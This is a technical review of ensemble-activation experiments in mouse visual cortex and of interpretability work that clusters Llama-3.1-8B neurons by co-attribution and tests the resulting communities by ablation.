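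In the second experiment, Carrillo-Reid and colleagues made the patterns fainter, which reduced performance to 58.3%. Activating at least two pattern completion cells raised it to 82.6%. The mice licked correctly more often and incorrectly less often. With these cells activated, the Go ensemble responded to 91.5% of Go stimuli, up from 46.7%. When they activated other members of the ensemble instead, it responded to only 47.5%. Being co-active with the ensemble was therefore not enough for a cell to trigger it.

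In the third experiment, the mice saw only a grey screen. Activating two pattern completion cells brought back the whole Go ensemble in about 5% of trials. Performance was 70.8% in those trials and 18.3% when only part of the ensemble became active.

This last result is limited evidence of causation, because the researchers chose when to activate the two cells but not whether the rest of the ensemble would follow. If a mouse was more alert or already about to lick, both the ensemble's activation and the lick might have been more likely. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, because it compares trials in which the researchers activated the cells with trials in which they didn't.

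### Cells that respond to the same pattern

Carrillo-Reid and Calderon distinguish this approach from experiments that choose cells by their average response during a task. For example, in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel, Kim and colleagues selected cells in the visual cortex by whether they preferred vertical or horizontal stripes, without using co-activation. Cells with the same preference tend to fire together when the animal sees that pattern, so the experiment still tests whether cells with a common cause have a common effect.

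In four mice with no training on the task, Marshel and colleagues activated groups of about 30 such cells and, for comparison, random groups of the same size. Activating cells that preferred vertical stripes tended to activate other cells with the same preference, and likewise for horizontal stripes. They also trained a classifier to identify which pattern a mouse was seeing from the activity of cells that the laser never targeted. The classifier could often identify which of the two selected groups they had activated, even though the mouse saw no pattern. With random groups, it did no better than with no stimulation.

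They then trained seven other mice to lick for one pattern and not for the other. One mouse could tell the two groups of cells apart in the first session without seeing any pattern. The other six could do so after sessions in which the researchers activated the cells while showing faint patterns. Over the following weeks, five mice responded correctly in 89.5% of trials with laser activation alone and 91.1% of trials with real patterns.

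The mice received rewards and punishments in the laser trials too, so they might have learned to associate particular cells with a reward. A control used the same training with random groups of cells. Only one of six mice could distinguish these groups immediately afterwards, though three of seven eventually learned to. But in the trained mice, the laser activated fewer cells in the random groups, which could explain part of the difference.

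A better test used new groups of cells that the laser had never targeted. All three mice in this test could immediately distinguish a new group that preferred vertical stripes from one that preferred horizontal stripes. A fourth mouse, which never saw a real pattern while the laser activated the new groups, could too. Mice that had learned to distinguish one pair of random groups could not distinguish new random groups. The four mice must therefore have learned something about the shared preference, not just about particular cells.

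About 20 cells were enough for nearly perfect performance, and the two most sensitive mice could distinguish groups of only two cells in a deep layer of the cortex. Activating deep cells affected behaviour more than activating the same number of cells nearer the surface. Two ensembles with the same size and preference can therefore differ in how strongly they influence behaviour.

Later, *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* activated groups of cells with a shared preference while recording from surrounding areas. A classifier trained only on responses to real patterns could recognise the resulting activity. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* extended these tests to movement. It chose the cells that best helped a classifier predict whether a mouse was pushing or pulling. This selects cells for the information they carry,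 which again differs from selecting them for firing together.

The visual cortex may be a favourable case because its cells are connected to one another. Marshel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that nearby cells with the same preference have more and stronger connections, so activating some of them can activate others, as Hebb proposed. Their training also seems to have created such connections, because random groups began to activate cells that preferred the pattern shown with them. Neurons within a layer of a language model lack such connections, so activating a few can't activate the rest.

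Even in the visual cortex, a preference that cells share doesn't always predict the effect of activating them. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* found that activating cells with the same preference can have opposite effects on the surrounding network, depending on how many the researchers activate.

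## Neuron communities found by co-attribution in a language model

Neurons that fire together may often have different effects, so a search for functional groups can start from effects rather than activity. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues linked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that strongly influence the same predictions, a relation that can be called co-attribution. They then clustered the resulting graph and tested the groups by ablation. The groups explained part of the model's computation on more than three times as many prompts as random regroupings of the same neurons. Groups built from activity alone did no better than the random ones.

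### From ten million prompts to a graph

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical texts. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million others, including code, quiz questions and text in other languages. Each prompt stops at some token, and the model predicts the next one. The attribution score of a neuron is

a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

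where h is the neuron's activity on the last token of the prompt and ŷ is the token the model considers most likely. The score estimates how much the log probability of ŷ would change if h were zero. If h is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the score is 0.6, which means that the neuron raises or lowers the token's probability by a factor of about 1.8. The absolute value hides which of the two it does.

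Shilov and colleagues checked the score on neurons with a known role. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had found 28 neurons in layer 18 that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition, even when the question is which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8, then turns 14 into February. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's 14,336 neurons by their average score on such questions. For plain addition, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons, and for weekdays, 14 of the 15 relevant ones. Forty random neurons would usually include none.

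This shows that the score finds important neurons when a researcher supplies prompts of one kind, but it doesn't test the clustering. Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 neurons form several clusters, each tracking the sum with a different period (a period of 10 gives the last digit, for example). A good grouping method might therefore return several groups for these neurons.

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 in total. They left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons. Because they ranked neurons within each layer, the list includes five neurons even from layers that hardly matter for the prompt.

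The average neuron is on the list for about 3,500 of the ten million prompts, and two such neurons would appear together on 1.2 prompts by chance. By the z-score formula given earlier, 11 joint appearances are enough to link them. Shilov and colleagues used a stricter criterion for clustering, applying the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model and z-scores as link weights. With this method, the resolution γ sets the minimum average z within a community. Their six values of γ, from 32 to 1,024, correspond to average phi coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.32. At γ = 256, two average neurons would need about 280 joint appearances to reach the minimum.

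They pooled the communities from all six resolutions and kept those with up to 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts.

### Three tests

The tests compare the model's normal next-token prediction p with its prediction after an intervention on the last token. The intervention covers a set of layers S, which can be all the layers that the community spans or any unbroken run of them. A community has to meet three conditions on the same prompt and the same layers:

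- **Community necessity:** KL(p ‖ prediction without the community's neurons in S) ≥ 0.7
- **Sufficiency:** KL(p ‖ prediction with only the community and the always-on neurons in S) ≤ 0.2
- **Layer necessity:** KL(p ‖ prediction with only the always-on neurons in S) ≥ 0.7

Removing a neuron means setting it to zero. "Only" refers to the feed-forward neurons in S. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to 82%.

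A community fails the first test if other neurons can perform the same function, and the second if it depends on neurons that the clustering left out.

Layer necessity is required because a community can pass the sufficiency test trivially. If a layer contributes almost nothing on some prompt, removing all its neurons doesn't change the prediction, so any group of neurons would count as sufficient. Community necessity excludes most of these cases, since a small group rarely matters when the whole layer doesn't. But it misses cases in which the other neurons cause the damage. For example, removing a community's neuron in layer 5 might make neurons in layer 8 respond in a way that breaks the prediction, and removing those as well might restore it. The layer test excludes such cases because it requires the prediction to fail when both the community and the other neurons are removed.

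A prompt counts as "explained" if at least one community passes all three tests in at least one layer. This is a weak sense of the word, because it means only that a few neurons can replace all the feed-forward neurons of those layers on the last token. The other layers, the attention heads and the processing of earlier tokens run as normal.

### How many prompts the communities explain

About one held-out prompt in ten met this definition:

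| Requirement | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, communities of up to 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least eight layers, communities of up to 16 neurons | 2.5% |

Most explained prompts therefore involve several layers at once, and small communities account for much of the coverage. These are shares of all prompts, including any on which no tested layer passes the layer test and no community could succeed. Excluding any such prompts would raise the shares.

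Coverage was almost the same on the prompts used for discovery (10.2%), so the communities are not tailored to those prompts. This is expected with millions of prompts drawn from the same sources.

Coverage is also uneven. At γ = 256, ten communities together explained about 1.5% of prompts, while thousands of others each explained very few. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label the 5,281 communities at this resolution that explained at least ten prompts. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42% of these communities and 31% of the prompts explained. Grammar accounted for 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts. The retrieval and computation category, which includes arithmetic and copying from the context, accounted for 4% of the communities and 3% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

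Some examples are easy to interpret. Removing nine neurons in nine layers made the model continue a sentence about ten cards in five envelopes with "there is" instead of "there are". Removing 42 neurons changed the factorisation of 799 from 17 × 47 to 17 × 43. Another community, of two neurons, suppresses the word "fractions". When Shilov and colleagues removed both neurons after "we could conceivably give", the word's probability rose from 21% to 74%.

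### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, appears to make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential". Without the six neurons, it predicts "crucial", as if the article had been "a".

The full community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in "an". The community could still have failed on most other prompts that end this way, so Shilov and colleagues also drew 8,000 such prompts regardless of the test results:

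| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten neurons can therefore stand in for 86,016 on the last token of most of these prompts. Removing the six has little effect on some prompts, including set phrases such as "to give you an example", where the model can predict the next word without them.

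On a typical prompt, though, removing the six did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers. Some of the remaining neurons must push the prediction in the wrong direction, or disrupt it when the six are missing. Interactions like this make a separate layer test useful.

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community passed the tests. They removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, then tried all 64 combinations of the six. The results include these:

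| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest individual effect, but the other five can replace it almost perfectly. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly substitute for one another.

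Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Passing the group tests therefore doesn't show that the members contribute equally, or even that each one is needed.

### Attribution against activation

The most direct evidence on co-activation comes from a smaller experiment with one million discovery prompts. Shilov and colleagues changed how they chose the five neurons per layer and kept the clustering and the tests the same. They also built a baseline by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer. Each shuffled group kept its size and its layers, and each neuron belonged to as many groups as before. The table shows how many of about 850,000 prompts the first 10,000 groups explained:

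| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation × gradient, groups shuffled | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
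| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |

The shuffled groups contain the same influential neurons as the real ones but explain less than a third as many prompts. The real groups' high coverage therefore depends on how the neurons are grouped, not just on how influential they are.

In the baseline, about 3% of prompts can be explained without meaningful groups, so the headline figure of 10.3% should be compared with that. The tests offer many chances to pass, since a community that spans 15 layers has 120 possible runs of layers. Some shuffled groups probably also pass because they contain one neuron that is critical by itself. Shilov and colleagues report this baseline only for the loosest definition, so it is unclear how many prompts shuffled groups would explain across four or 12 layers.

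Choosing neurons by activation alone gave slightly lower coverage than the shuffled groups. The scale of the activations can't explain this, because standardising each neuron's activity didn't help. Choosing by gradient alone worked much better than by activation alone, although this leaves out whether a neuron is active. This fits the mismatch between upstream and downstream similarity described in the previous section, since only the gradient measures downstream effects.

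But using activation scores changes which neurons are selected as well as how they are grouped, and many highly active neurons may have little effect on the prediction. The shuffled groups have an advantage because they consist of neurons chosen for their influence. The activation groups might still be better than shuffled versions of themselves. A fairer test of co-activation would cluster the neurons with high attribution scores by how their activity varies together.

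The experiment also counts two neurons as co-active only when both are among the five most active in their layers. A correlation across all prompts would take moderate activity into account, and a lower threshold would include more neurons per prompt. Dictionary features might also behave differently. The result shows that the strongest activations are a poor guide to functional groups in this model, but other co-activation measures might still work.

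### Effects outside the last token

Shilov and colleagues measured attribution and intervened only at the last token of each prompt. This suits the "an" community, because the word that matters is the last token. But in "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they appear. The method can't link those neurons to the ones that add the numbers at the equals sign.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such distant effects are in the chat version of the same model. They identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to predicting the next token. In layer 0, this neuron was active on an earlier token more than half the time. Distant contributions were less common in later layers, so the communities are likely to be least complete in the early layers.

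### What zero ablation measures

Ablating a neuron by setting its activity to zero can replace its signal with a different one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* with pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement the model has read. Zero is on the "false" side, twice as far from the midpoint as 1, so ablating the neuron sends an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. If the two activities were 2 and −2, zero would be the midpoint, and ablation would only erase the signal.

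More generally, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly any intervention puts the model into a state that never occurred in training. This mainly weakens the two necessity tests, because an unfamiliar state can damage the prediction even if the removed neurons had no relevant function. It is less of a problem for sufficiency, because when six neurons preserve the prediction after Shilov and colleagues set some 86,000 others to zero, they do so despite the unfamiliar state.

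Repeating the necessity tests with each neuron set to its average activity instead of zero would show how much this matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made this change in their ablation experiments on five language models, and their conclusions held.

Ablation can also make a group look less important than it is, because other parts of the network seem to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for attention layers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation is already present in the normal model, where some later neurons constantly oppose an earlier signal and oppose it less when it weakens. They examined 81 directions (mostly single neurons) that are associated with words for "true" and "false" and can receive the signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The proportions may differ for other tasks.

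Such opposing neurons could also distort the communities. They strongly influence the same predictions as the neurons they oppose, and the attribution score does not record the direction of an effect, so co-attribution may put both in one group. The effects of removing the whole group would then partly cancel out.

The clustering method in *ADAG* avoids this by comparing neurons both by which input tokens drive them and by which outputs they raise or lower. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high (0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18). With 16 clusters on questions about state capitals, 0.1% of the neuron pairs within clusters had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for ordinary k-means. The researcher has to choose the prompts first, so the method can organise the neurons behind a known behaviour but can't discover new behaviours.

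### Sensitivity to resolution, data and score

Each run of the Leiden algorithm puts every neuron in only one community. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but mostly between a small group and a larger one that contains it. Pooling probably doesn't help with a neuron like S in the earlier five-unit example, which serves two functions.

Communities found at the best single resolution, γ = 256, explained 5.7% of prompts, and those from all six resolutions together explained 10.3%, so nearly half of the explained prompts depend on communities missed at γ = 256. Extending the search to 14 values added less than 0.1 percentage points, so finer tuning of γ is unlikely to explain the remaining 90% of prompts.

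Shilov and colleagues also found the communities sensitive to the data used to build the graph. Total coverage seems less sensitive, since it was almost as high with one million prompts as in the main run with ten million. But two searches could explain a similar share of prompts with different communities, so measuring coverage can't replace repeating the whole search on new data, as suggested earlier.

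Results also vary with the attribution formula. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based methods on six tasks, and the sets of important neurons the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.16. In the table above, four versions of the score explained between 8.7% and 9.9% of prompts, but this doesn't show that they produced the same groups.

Their results also suggest why most prompts remain unexplained. For each example of a task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical selection. Yet on most tasks, removing these recurring neurons did clearly more damage than removing the same number of random neurons, and it hurt performance on the task they came from far more than on the other tasks. A small set of recurring neurons combined with a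 large set that changes between examples would produce the low coverage that Shilov and colleagues found. They also mention simpler explanations, such as too few relevant prompts or groups that the clustering failed to put together.

### Clustering predictions before finding units

In the earlier *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also searched for functional groups without choosing the behaviours in advance, but they worked in the opposite order. They first grouped predictions that the model seemed to make in similar ways, then looked for the dictionary features behind each group.

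The first step comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). For each token, it calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same weights to predict both. Spectral clustering then groups tokens with similar gradients.

Marks and colleagues applied several versions of this to Pythia-70M, which is much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. They used only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, and left out those it could have copied from a repeated pair of tokens. They clustered 8,192 tokens by activations or estimated effects, or 100,000 by gradients. For each cluster, they estimated how much setting each dictionary feature to zero would reduce the probability of the correct token. They summed these estimates over all positions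 in the text, averaged them over the cluster, and kept the features with the largest effects and the links between them. This produced thousands of "feature circuits".

This order avoids two limits of co-attribution. A feature can belong to any number of circuits, because the algorithm divides the predictions rather than the features into separate groups. The circuits can also include features that act on earlier tokens.

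The drawback is that a cluster of predictions may involve more than one mechanism. One cluster contained predictions of the word "to" before a verb, and its circuit combined two mechanisms, one for phrases like "excited to" and another for phrases like "asked us to". *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* acknowledges that its clustering assumes a single skill behind each token, which is probably unrealistic.

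Testing whether a circuit is sufficient would not reveal such a mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the two tasks rely on largely different mechanisms. Likewise, a community of 100 neurons could pass all three tests on two kinds of prompts because it contains two smaller groups, one for each kind.

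Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on researcher-designed grammar tasks. Fewer than 100 nodes, mostly dictionary features, accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues later closed most of that gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, so the choice of unit may matter less than it once seemed.

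Marks and colleagues gave examples of the circuits they discovered automatically and described systematic evaluation as an open problem. We therefore cannot say whether their order of steps finds more functional groups than co-attribution does. Researchers could apply the three tests from the Llama study to these circuits with few changes, and add a baseline that swaps features between circuits in the same layer.
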